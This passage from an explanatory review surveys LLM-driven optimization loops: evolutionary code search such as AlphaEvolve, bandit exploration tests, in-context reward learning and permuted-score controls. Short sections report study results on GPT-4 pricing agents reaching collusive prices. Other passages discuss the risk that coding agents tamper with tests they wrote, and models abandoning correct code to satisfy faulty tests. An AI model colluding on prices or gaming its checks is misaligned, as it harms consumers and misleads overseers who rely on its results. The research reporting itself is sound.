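2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the task description.
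3. The optimizer model proposes an edit to the parent, such as replacing the grid with a spiral.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, checks both conditions and adds up the radii.
5. The software stores the new program in the database with its score.

The choice of parent controls the balance between exploration and exploitation. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe several rules for it. One uses only the ranking, where the program in place k has a probability proportional to k^−α. With α = 0 every program is equally likely, and with a very large α the search almost always picks the best. Another rule also favours programs that the search has rarely used. It gives each program the weight

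```
w = σ(λ(F − M)) × 1/(1 + N)
```

Here F is the program's score, M is the median score, and N is the number of children the program already has. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the score matters. The table compares the two rules on three invented programs, with α = 1 and λ = 10.

| Program | Score | Children so far | Chance under the ranking rule | Chance under the weighted rule |
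|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.62 | 5 | 55% | 15% |
| B | 2.58 | 1 | 27% | 38% |
| C | 2.50 | 0 | 18% | 47% |

Under the weighted rule, the worst program is the most likely parent because the search has not yet tried to improve it. It becomes less likely to be chosen as it produces children. Many systems also divide the database into "islands", separate populations that only occasionally exchange programs, so that one early success does not dominate the search.

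In step 3, the model usually returns a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with. The user marks which parts of the file may change, and ShinkaEvolve rejects any edit that touches the rest. It also filters out near-copies before evaluating them. It compares each new program numerically with the others on its island, and if the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, another model checks whether the difference is meaningful.

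The resulting programs are mostly elaborate search procedures. *EvoAlloc* (2026) reproduces one that starts from five different layouts and adjusts the centres in each for up to 35,000 steps. The program then refines the positions, calculates the best radii for each layout and returns the layout whose radii have the largest sum.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists the best known total as 2.634 until 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. Together, the two systems added only 0.002 to a record that was already about 0.093 above the grid.

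ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 evaluations, whereas earlier systems typically used thousands, according to Lange and colleagues. But it had help from its default prompt, which, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), stated the best known total and suggested putting circles in the corners and optimizing the radii with a particular software package.

The systems also check overlaps differently. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows none, while ShinkaEvolve's allows overlaps of up to one ten-millionth. That tolerance could add only about two millionths to the total, much less than the gap between the two records, but it would matter if the records were closer.

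### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early system of this kind. It used small language models and millions of samples to evolve a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It is best known for finding new solutions to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of grid points with no three in a line, where each coordinate takes one of three values.

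*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and it needs only thousands of samples. Each FunSearch evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate, spread over many machines. AlphaEvolve also does better as the underlying language model improves, while FunSearch gained nothing from larger models.

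AlphaEvolve has four main components:

- The prompt sampler combines earlier programs and their scores with background material, such as equations or research papers. It can also include instructions that a language model wrote and that evolve in a database of their own.
- The optimizer is a pair of models. In the 2025 experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
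- The evaluators can test candidates in stages, beginning with easy cases, so that faulty programs use little computing time. They can return several scores. Optimizing more than one often improves the main score too, perhaps because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples.
- The program database uses islands together with a method that preserves different types of program.

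Novikov and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to test how much each contributed. They used matrix multiplication and, for some parts, the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Every removal made the results worse at the same computing budget, including leaving out the background material and using only a small model.

The most informative comparison is with the version without evolution, which always gave the model the initial program instead of earlier successes and so was close to best-of-N sampling. It did worse than the full system on both tasks. But the model had to make all its improvements in a single edit, so the result is clearer evidence for the value of accumulating edits than for the value of showing the model scores.

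### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, by multiplying sums of entries and then adding and subtracting the products. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method first on the blocks and then within each block multiplication takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

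AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of real or complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Removing one multiplication matters because large matrices can be split into blocks, and the same method can be applied again within each block. The work for an n-by-n matrix then grows roughly as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81.

The optimizer model found the 48 multiplications indirectly, by improving a numerical program that searched for them. The program began as a standard algorithm. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and returned the fewest multiplications that version found and the share of starts that reached that number. The share can show progress even when the best count stays the same. The evaluator also rounded the entries to whole or half numbers so that it would accept only an exact method. The successful program took 15 edits,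 which added random noise and a penalty for values far from a whole or half number, among other changes.

The evolved programs improved the best known count for 14 sizes of matrix. For 3-by-3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the known 23.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon converted the 48-multiplication method into one that uses only ordinary fractions. They used a change of coordinates that turns one valid method into another with the same number of multiplications. They also note that an earlier paper had announced a similar result, which complicates AlphaEvolve's claim to be first. In 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* presented another 48-multiplication version.

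In *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, Agarwal (2026) studied one of an infinite family of 48-term methods for multiplying matrices. Agarwal proved that any shorter method would have to discard at least 13 of this method's 48 terms, so a search that changes only a few terms cannot shorten it. The proof does not rule out a 47-term method.

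### Gains in Google's own systems

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on software and hardware that Google runs on a large scale.

| Task | Result | How Google checked correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of computing capacity on average | The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% | The edits left the underlying calculation alone |
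| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary parts | Formal checks and review by the chip's designers |
| Compiled code for attention, a central calculation in language models | 32% faster | Tests on random inputs, then review by experts |

The data centre rule is short enough to explain in full. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's priority is then

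```
−(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal. If a job would take 20% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory on one machine, the priority is −2.4. If it would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory on another, the priority is −4.75, so the scheduler ranks the first machine higher. This avoids filling a machine's memory while leaving its processors idle.

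The evidence for this gain is strong. The engineers developed the rule in a simulator using past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured the effect again after deploying it everywhere. They also kept half of the input sizes for the matrix multiplications out of the search. The circuit result is less impressive because other design tools independently found the same simplification at a later stage.

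A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, where earlier efforts had taken people months. Its new rules for reorganizing stored files in Spanner, Google's database, reduced excess writing to storage by 20%. Outside companies also use the system. The logistics firm FM Logistic used it to find routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones.

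### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most, so a small team could test many problems that would otherwise each need a specialist project.

Hints made a large difference. In one problem, the goal was to find a small set of points, called a Nikodym set, in a grid of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. After the researchers told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, it immediately found sets that were almost that good, and it later found several that matched. AlphaEvolve also always did better when the user was an expert on the problem.

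A cheaper model was sometimes better value than the strongest one. On a simple problem about functions, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model missed the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models were sometimes worse than runs that mixed the two, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

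The researchers sometimes asked for a program that would work for every size of a problem. The evaluator could test it on only a limited number of sizes, so a high score did not prove that it worked on the rest. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a related problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a computer-checked proof. For harder versions of the problem, the researchers had to check the proofs by hand.

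AlphaEvolve worked best where small improvements in the score led towards a good solution. Georgiev and colleagues thought it suited problems that people could have solved by combining standard ideas, given enough time, but was probably the wrong tool where progress required a deep new insight.

### Open systems and cheaper results

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other groups have built open versions. Lange and colleagues' ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, chooses among several language models according to how much their recent edits improved on the parent program. The team also used it to evolve the harness of a mathematics agent, which is close to an agent rewriting its own code.

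CodeEvolve splits its work between refining good programs and exploring new approaches, and it explores more when progress stalls. It includes a program's recent ancestors in the model's prompt only when refining. In *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets and the same language models, it did better than ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of the nine. Using a freely available model with 30 billion weights, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve at packing circles in a square, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading commercial models.

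OpenEvolve has also produced new mathematics. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used it to look for tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, in which no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. Other mathematicians had proved that a table with 12 rows and 22 columns can have at most 132 ones under this rule, and the loop found a table with 132. This and two similar finds settled three open cases, for less than $30 each.

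The same study also tested the loop on seven cases with known answers, and the loop found the best possible table in only four. Its best tables for the 41 cases that remain open may therefore not be the best possible.

### From a fixed loop to an agent that runs experiments

In the systems above, ordinary software chooses the parent, writes the prompt and runs the evaluator, while the language model only proposes edits. In 2026, programmers increasingly gave all of this work to a coding agent, which can read files, run commands and decide what to try next.

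In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small example with about 630 lines of code for training a small language model on one graphics processor. According to Karpathy's announcement, reproduced on the website Garry's List, a person edits the written instructions and an AI agent edits the training code. After each change, the agent trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures its error on text kept out of training. If the error is lower, the agent saves the change and continues from there.

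With the five-minute limit, the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 overnight. The limit also makes very different changes comparable, because the agent can't improve the score by training for longer. But the design that works best for five minutes on one processor may not be best for a longer run or a different machine.

*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents working on Karpathy's related project nanochat made 110 changes to the code in 12 hours, which reduced the error without slowing the training. The agents train a separate, much smaller model, and their own weights stay frozen.

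Autoresearch explores less than an evolutionary system because it follows a single line of improvements instead of keeping a population of alternatives. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy wanted the next version to have many agents exploring different directions in parallel.

### Making existing code faster

In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, the programmer Max Woolf (2026) used a similar approach to speed up software written in Rust, a language designed for fast and safe programs. Woolf began with UMAP, a widely used method for simplifying large datasets, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write a new version from scratch. Claude also wrote timing tests on datasets of different sizes, because a change that speeds up the code on small datasets can slow it down on large ones.

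Woolf first told the agent to keep going until the code was as fast as it could be. It adjusted a few settings and stopped, with little gain. A second prompt worked much better. It required the agent to do the following:

- measure the original speed before changing anything
- make every test at least 1.2 times faster than that
- never tamper with the tests
- avoid "unsafe" code, which bypasses some of Rust's protections against memory errors
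- report each result relative to the original speed

The agent reached the target and went on improving the code. Over several months and model generations, Woolf got speed-ups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the type of program. Because the models changed during that time, these figures do not show how much of the speed-up came from repeated feedback and how much from better models.

In large codebases, engineers can apply the loop to one part at a time by marking only that part as editable. The Spanner and data centre results came from replacing a decision rule inside a much larger system. Restricting the edits keeps the search manageable, but a change that speeds up one part may slow down another, so engineers need to measure the whole system as well.

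A search can also overfit to speed tests, as Yang and colleagues saw with prompt scores. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite descriptions of scheduling and design problems so that a standard solver would finish sooner. They checked every answer against the original description, chose the final version using a second set of problems, and measured its speed on a third. Choosing on the second set gave larger gains on the third for all ten search strategies they compared. Showing the model a varied selection of earlier attempts worked better than showing it only the latest or the fastest.

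### What the evaluator must be like

All these systems need an evaluator that works without a person and is efficient enough to run hundreds or thousands of times, which rules out tasks that require laboratory work by hand. Karpathy, quoted in Fortune, says an agent can work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a more efficient stand-in, such as training a smaller model.

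The score should also reward partial progress. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs would have given the search little guidance, because a near miss counts the same as a wide gap. Scoring the distances between the cylinders led to better results sooner. Bhan and colleagues had each program produce two tables. The first had to obey the rule exactly, and the program earned points for the ones in it. The second could break the rule, and the program earned some credit if the violations were rarer than chance would predict.

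An evaluator that gives partial credit must not rank an invalid solution first. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes checked a condition only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve found solutions that violated it between those points. The evaluator therefore needs an exact final check where possible. Running times vary between runs, so it needs to measure them repeatedly. Woolf's timing software, for instance, calculates whether a difference is larger than the noise. The optimizer must also be unable to change the tests. AlphaEvolve's evaluation code lies outside the blocks that the model may edit, whereas Woolf's agent wrote the tests itself, and Woolf only instructed it not to tamper with them.

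Writing such an evaluator can be the hardest part. Georgiev and colleagues typically needed only a few hours, but they were working on mathematical problems with precise definitions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions.

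## Can models improve strategies for acting over time?

Strategies are harder to score than programs, which an evaluator can compare by running them on the same tests. In a game or a market, each attempt is a series of actions, and its score may arrive only at the end, depend partly on luck, or change because an opponent has changed. The optimizer model has to work out which actions earned the score, a problem known as credit assignment, and decide how long to keep trying actions that look worse so far.

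### The bandit problem and regret

Researchers use the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, to isolate the choice between exploring and exploiting. A player faces several arms, each with an unknown average payout. On every turn, the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's payout. *DORA Explorer* (2026) calls this a minimal "unit test" for exploration strategies.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected payout lost by not pulling the best arm every time:

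```
R = T·μ* − E[ μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + ... + μ(a_T) ]
```

Here T is the number of turns, μ* is the average payout of the best arm, μ(aₜ) is the average payout of the arm pulled on turn t, and E is the average over random outcomes.

Suppose arm A pays $1 on 60% of pulls and arm B pays $1 on 40%. Over 100 turns, a player who always pulls A expects $60 and has zero regret. Choosing at random gives an expected $50 and a regret of $10, and always pulling B gives a regret of $20.

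A greedy player tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the better average so far. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A pays nothing on its first pull and B pays $1. B's average can then never fall to A's average of zero, so the player never pulls A again. The regret in that case is 99 × 0.2 = 19.8, and it grows with every further pull.

An algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", avoids this trap by giving a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. In its standard form, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

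```
average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)
```

where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. After the same unlucky start, UCB returns to A by the seventh turn at the latest, even if B has paid out every time. Another standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

### Early experiments with language models

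*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The researchers varied five features of the prompt, which gave 32 designs. One feature was whether the prompt listed every past turn or gave only the average payout of each button.

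Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. It used GPT-4, a hint about the need to explore, a summary of the average payouts, and an instruction to reason step by step. Its rewards were similar to those of Thompson sampling.

With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 often settled on one button too early. In more than 60% of 20 runs, each lasting 500 turns, it chose the best button only a few times and then never again. When prompts asked for a probability for each button, GPT-4 tended to fail in the opposite way and kept choosing all five about equally often.

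The summary helped even when the prompt included the hint and the reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 turns, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the full list. UCB did the same in 2% of runs and the greedy rule in 47%. Ordinary software calculated the summary. This is simple for five buttons, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that it is much harder when there are many options and the agent has tried each only a few times.

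A model that settles on one option too early can still score well in a short test. Over 100 turns, the basic prompt had a higher median reward than the successful prompt, because the runs that happened to find the best button early kept pressing it. Over 500 turns, the basic prompt did much worse than the standard algorithms.

### What newer models do

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave newer models a choice of three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. The prompt summarized past payouts, as in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' successful design. The researchers changed the names of the options, which a classical algorithm never sees. Some names were random strings, and others were misleading, such as "Highest" for the option that paid least.

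The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). The ranges cover three versions of the task, about slot machines, farming and clothing.

| Player | Random names | "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.79 to 1.00 |

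With neutral names, two of the three models matched UCB. The problem was easy, though, because the payouts in these runs had no noise, so one try of each option was enough to find the best. Misleading names kept Qwen and OLMo from trying every option. Gemini was more robust, although its regret rose to 0.56 when clothing names suggested the wrong choice.

Negative scores also led the models to explore much more. They did so when the options scored −25, −50 and −75, although the gaps between the options were the same as with positive scores. Austin and colleagues think that models evaluate a score against a scale learned from their training text, so they treat a positive score as good enough to stop searching.

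### From written lessons to raw rewards

Most tasks for agents require a sequence of actions. *Reflexion* (2023) introduced an influential way to improve at them without changing the model's weights. After each attempt, the model uses the score to write a short account of what went wrong, and the software adds this text to the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this method raised the success rate on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. The gains were 20% on HotpotQA questions and up to 11% on Python programming problems.

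Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, removed the written lessons and relied on numbers. Their method is a form of in-context reinforcement learning, in which episodes and rewards accumulate in a frozen model's prompt. Each episode has three steps:

1. The software builds a prompt from the task description and all the earlier attempts that fit, with the word "Reward" and a number after each scored part.
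2. It adds an instruction. On alternate episodes, this asks for a response unlike any earlier one, or for the best response the model can give based on the attempts with the highest rewards.
3. The model responds, and the software stores the response with its new rewards.

One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The method solved 90%, compared with 49% for best-of-N sampling and 44% for Reflexion. The rewards were GPT-4.1's own estimates of whether each step could still lead to 24, so the model improved without outside feedback on whether its answers were correct. A version that only asked for different responses, without showing rewards, did clearly worse.

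ScienceWorld comes closer to testing how a model acts over time. An agent carries out school science experiments in a simulated building by typing actions, and it earns points only when it completes part of the task. With GPT-4.1 mini, in-context reinforcement learning scored about 20% higher than the other methods after enough episodes. In Reflexion, the model had access to the same rewards when it wrote its lessons, so in this case the raw record was more useful than the lessons.

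The advantage was smaller when the model reasoned at length before answering. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched off solved 33.3% using this method and 23.3% using Reflexion. With reasoning switched on, it solved 60.0% using either method.

Song and colleagues conclude that the models really do reinforcement learning inside the prompt. That interpretation is disputed because Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that a similar loop improved almost as much with false rewards.

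### Pricing agents that reached high prices

In the experiments above, the task stays the same while the agent practises, but in a market competitors react. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied two simulated firms that sold similar products and each let a GPT-4 agent set its price. Companies including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use such tools.

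Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, the agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also read two files it wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. It then rewrote both and chose a price. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer.

Each unit cost $1 to make. In the basic version of the market, if the firms charged p₁ and p₂, the first firm sold

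```
q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / ( e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 )
```

units, so a lower price attracted customers both from the competitor and from people who would otherwise not buy. The competitive price was about $1.47. At that price, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone, and each made a profit of about $22. If both charged $1.92, the price a monopolist would choose, each made about $34. But if one firm then cut its price to $1.60, it would make about $41 in that period while the other made $17. High prices therefore last only if each firm resists this temptation, for example because it expects the other to retaliate.

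All the prompts told the agent to maximize long-run profit and explore different prices, but their endings differed. The P1 version warned against "actions which undermine profitability", while the P2 version encouraged risky experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and looked at the last 50 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, although neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. P2 agents charged $1.69 on average. P1 agents charged considerably more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits were close to the maximum. P2 did not seem to work by giving agents new information, because P1 agents also said, in 20 out of 20 trials, that a lower price would sell more.

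When a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the P2 agent undercut the P1 agent and earned more. Telling P2 agents to value early profits over later ones made almost no difference.

The agents' notes influenced their prices. Fish and colleagues rewound completed runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about four cents on average, and sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. The changes were small, roughly 5% of a monopolist's markup, but they came only from altering the agent's two files of notes.

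The evidence of retaliation is weaker. When the competitor's price was 10 cents lower in one period, a P1 agent's price was on average only about one cent lower in the next, and a P2 agent's only a fifth of a cent lower. These lower prices are consistent with a strategy of punishing price cuts, but reductions this small would hardly deter a competitor who calculated the gains from undercutting.

A simpler test with only one firm shows the value of the notes more clearly. The agent settled on the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it kept both files, and in 6 of 12 when the software erased them after every period.

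In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was $1.79, still well above the competitive level.

### What replications found

Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, and 76% of P1 runs ended above the competitive price. But P2 agents charged less than the competitive price on average, so the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not replicate.

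Garra also tried three remedies on the agents. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought P1 prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers instead of the wording. Its agents used DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent was told to maximize long-term profit, and a "myopic" one considered only the short term.

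| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one classical learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices were most stable with a few similar sellers. Models of different sizes still kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the smaller model following the larger one.

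The format of the history can matter as much as the instructions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full record of both firms' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the result.

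### Adapting to opponents in games

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts its play over repeated games without training. It starts from a basic strategy, adapts to the opponent's habits and recalibrates its decisions as results come in. The paper tests the agent on three games with hidden information: Leduc Hold'em (a small version of poker), Liar's Dice and Goofspiel (a bidding game with cards).

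In Liar's Dice, SAGE improved payoffs by up to 127.6% over other language-model agents. In direct matches, it at least broke even on average against 8 of 10 opponents in Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, but against only 5 of 10 in Leduc Hold'em. These figures compare complete agents, so they don't show how much of the gain came from past results and how much from better reasoning about each move.

### Comparison with prompts and programs

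The evidence that feedback loops improve strategies is weaker than the evidence that they improve prompts and programs. Yang and colleagues tested their best instructions on more than a thousand new problems, and Google measured AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on workloads that the search had not used. But in ScienceWorld, the agent was scored on the same task it had been practising, so it may have learned to complete that task without learning anything that would help with another.

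Mistakes can also be harder to undo when a model acts over time. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes writing code over several attempts as "one-step recoverable", because the model can replace a bad program with a good one on its next attempt. But a wrong action in ScienceWorld can end the whole episode, and a price cut can change how a competitor behaves for several periods. Misleading scores can still cause mistakes in code, as *COBALT* also found that models sometimes abandon a correct program to satisfy a faulty test.

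Prior knowledge is a further complication. Keppo and colleagues note that language models were trained on textbooks about competition, so a pricing agent may start with a strategy instead of discovering one from its profits. Bichler and colleagues' comparison with classical algorithms fits this explanation. Bandit algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed 100,000 to 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price, and the language models earned more by exploiting these algorithms while they were still exploring. Most of that advantage disappeared against algorithms that also used the competitor's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

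## Do the models learn from the scores they are shown?

Prior knowledge, like the luck that comes with more attempts, can improve a feedback loop's results even if the optimizer model ignores every score. The model finds successes by working through its ideas. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model had to find genes whose removal changes a cell's appearance. In each of ten rounds it chose 100 genes, and software looked up their effects in a table of finished experiments. In one version of the test, the model was never shown which of its choices were hits, meaning genes that had an effect.

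Its total still rose from 5 hits after the first round to 28 after the last. Round 7 brought 6 hits, the most of any round, because the model had used up the groups of genes it usually picked from and moved on to neighbouring ones, which happened to contain more hits. On a chart, that jump would look like a breakthrough.

### Shuffling the scores

The permuted-score control tests whether the scores matter. Before each proposal, ordinary software shuffles the true scores among the past attempts. For example:

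```
true history:       (x₁, y₁)  (x₂, y₂)  (x₃, y₃)
shuffled history:   (x₁, y₃)  (x₂, y₁)  (x₃, y₂)
```

The model sees the same attempts, the same set of scores and a prompt of about the same length. Only the link between each attempt and its score has gone. The researchers still judge the final result by the true scores. The feedback effect is then

```
mean result with true scores − mean result with shuffled scores
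```

where both sets of runs have the same budget. A positive effect shows that the model uses the scores to its advantage, although the loop may still do no better than independent sampling.

In the cookie example, batches with 400, 300 and 200 grams of sugar scored 3.6, 4.3 and 3.9. Suppose the shuffle assigns them 4.3, 3.9 and 3.6 instead. A model that follows the scores will add sugar, and its next cookies will probably be worse. A model that relies on published recipes will propose about 280 grams whether or not the scores are shuffled, so its feedback effect will be close to zero.

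Shuffled scores are false information, which can be worse than none, so a large feedback effect can mean that true scores help, that false ones do harm, or both. Some researchers hide the scores instead, which shows how much better the model does with feedback than without it.

### No effect in older models

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, September 2025) applied the control to BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing system in which a language model chooses genes for experiments. Each of the five datasets covered more than 18,000 genes, of which between 654 and 943 were hits. The model chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and its prompt listed all the earlier choices with their outcomes. In the control runs, the software paired each gene with another gene's outcome.

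The table gives the number of hits after five rounds, averaged over the five datasets.

| Model | True outcomes | Shuffled outcomes | Feedback effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 | −1.0 |

None of the models did better when shown true outcomes than when shown shuffled ones. On a dataset about an immune signal called IL2, Claude found 59.4 hits with true outcomes and 57.6 with shuffled ones. A random choice of 640 genes would have included about 23 hits, so Claude chose well, but the feedback made almost no difference.

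One possible explanation is that the outcomes contained nothing useful to learn. Gupta and colleagues tested this by running two classical methods, a linear version of UCB and Bayesian optimization. These methods had no written knowledge of biology, and received the outcomes and a list of numbers for each gene, taken from inside the language model. The better of the two found more hits than the open models in nine of ten comparisons. On the IL2 dataset, Bayesian optimization found 147.8 hits, while Llama found 39.4 and Qwen found 33.2.

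Choosing the better classical method after seeing the results favours the classical methods, but that choice is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on IL2. On that dataset, at least, the outcomes held information that the language models did not use. The evidence that feedback had no effect at all is weaker, because five runs per dataset could easily miss a difference of a few hits.

### A large effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6

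In March 2026, Wainrib and colleagues reported the opposite result from a larger test. They used about 8,000 genes and ten measurements of a cell's appearance, such as the brightness of its nucleus. They did ten runs for each measurement under each of eight conditions, 800 in total. In the shuffled condition, they rearranged the labels "hit" and "miss" only within each round, so the model still received the true number of hits per round.

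| Condition | Average hits out of 1,000 choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Bayesian optimization | 19.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, outcomes shuffled | 18.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, outcomes hidden | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, true outcomes | 29.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, true outcomes and extra tools | 31.4 |

The feedback effect was 10.9 hits (29.3 − 18.4). The abstract gives 13.0, which compares the shuffled condition with the version in the last row. That version also received data on how each gene affected other features of the cell, and it kept a written list of hypotheses. About two of the 13 hits therefore come from these additions.

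Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The researchers treated each of the ten measurements as a single observation, and true outcomes gave better results on all ten. If shuffling made no difference, the probability that all ten would go in the same direction is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002. Correcting for the number of comparisons raises this to 0.003.

Shuffling the outcomes also sometimes did more harm than hiding them. On one measurement, the model found 43.1 hits with true outcomes, 17.0 with hidden outcomes and 12.5 with shuffled ones, because it followed false hits to unproductive groups of genes. On average, though, the difference between shuffled and hidden outcomes could be due to chance.

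The model's written reasoning suggests that when one gene in a protein complex was a hit, the model used that result to choose the other genes in the complex for testing. Related genes often have similar names, so ordinary software gave the model a hint by listing the five most common beginnings of the successful genes' names. The effect of feedback therefore comes from the model and this hint together.

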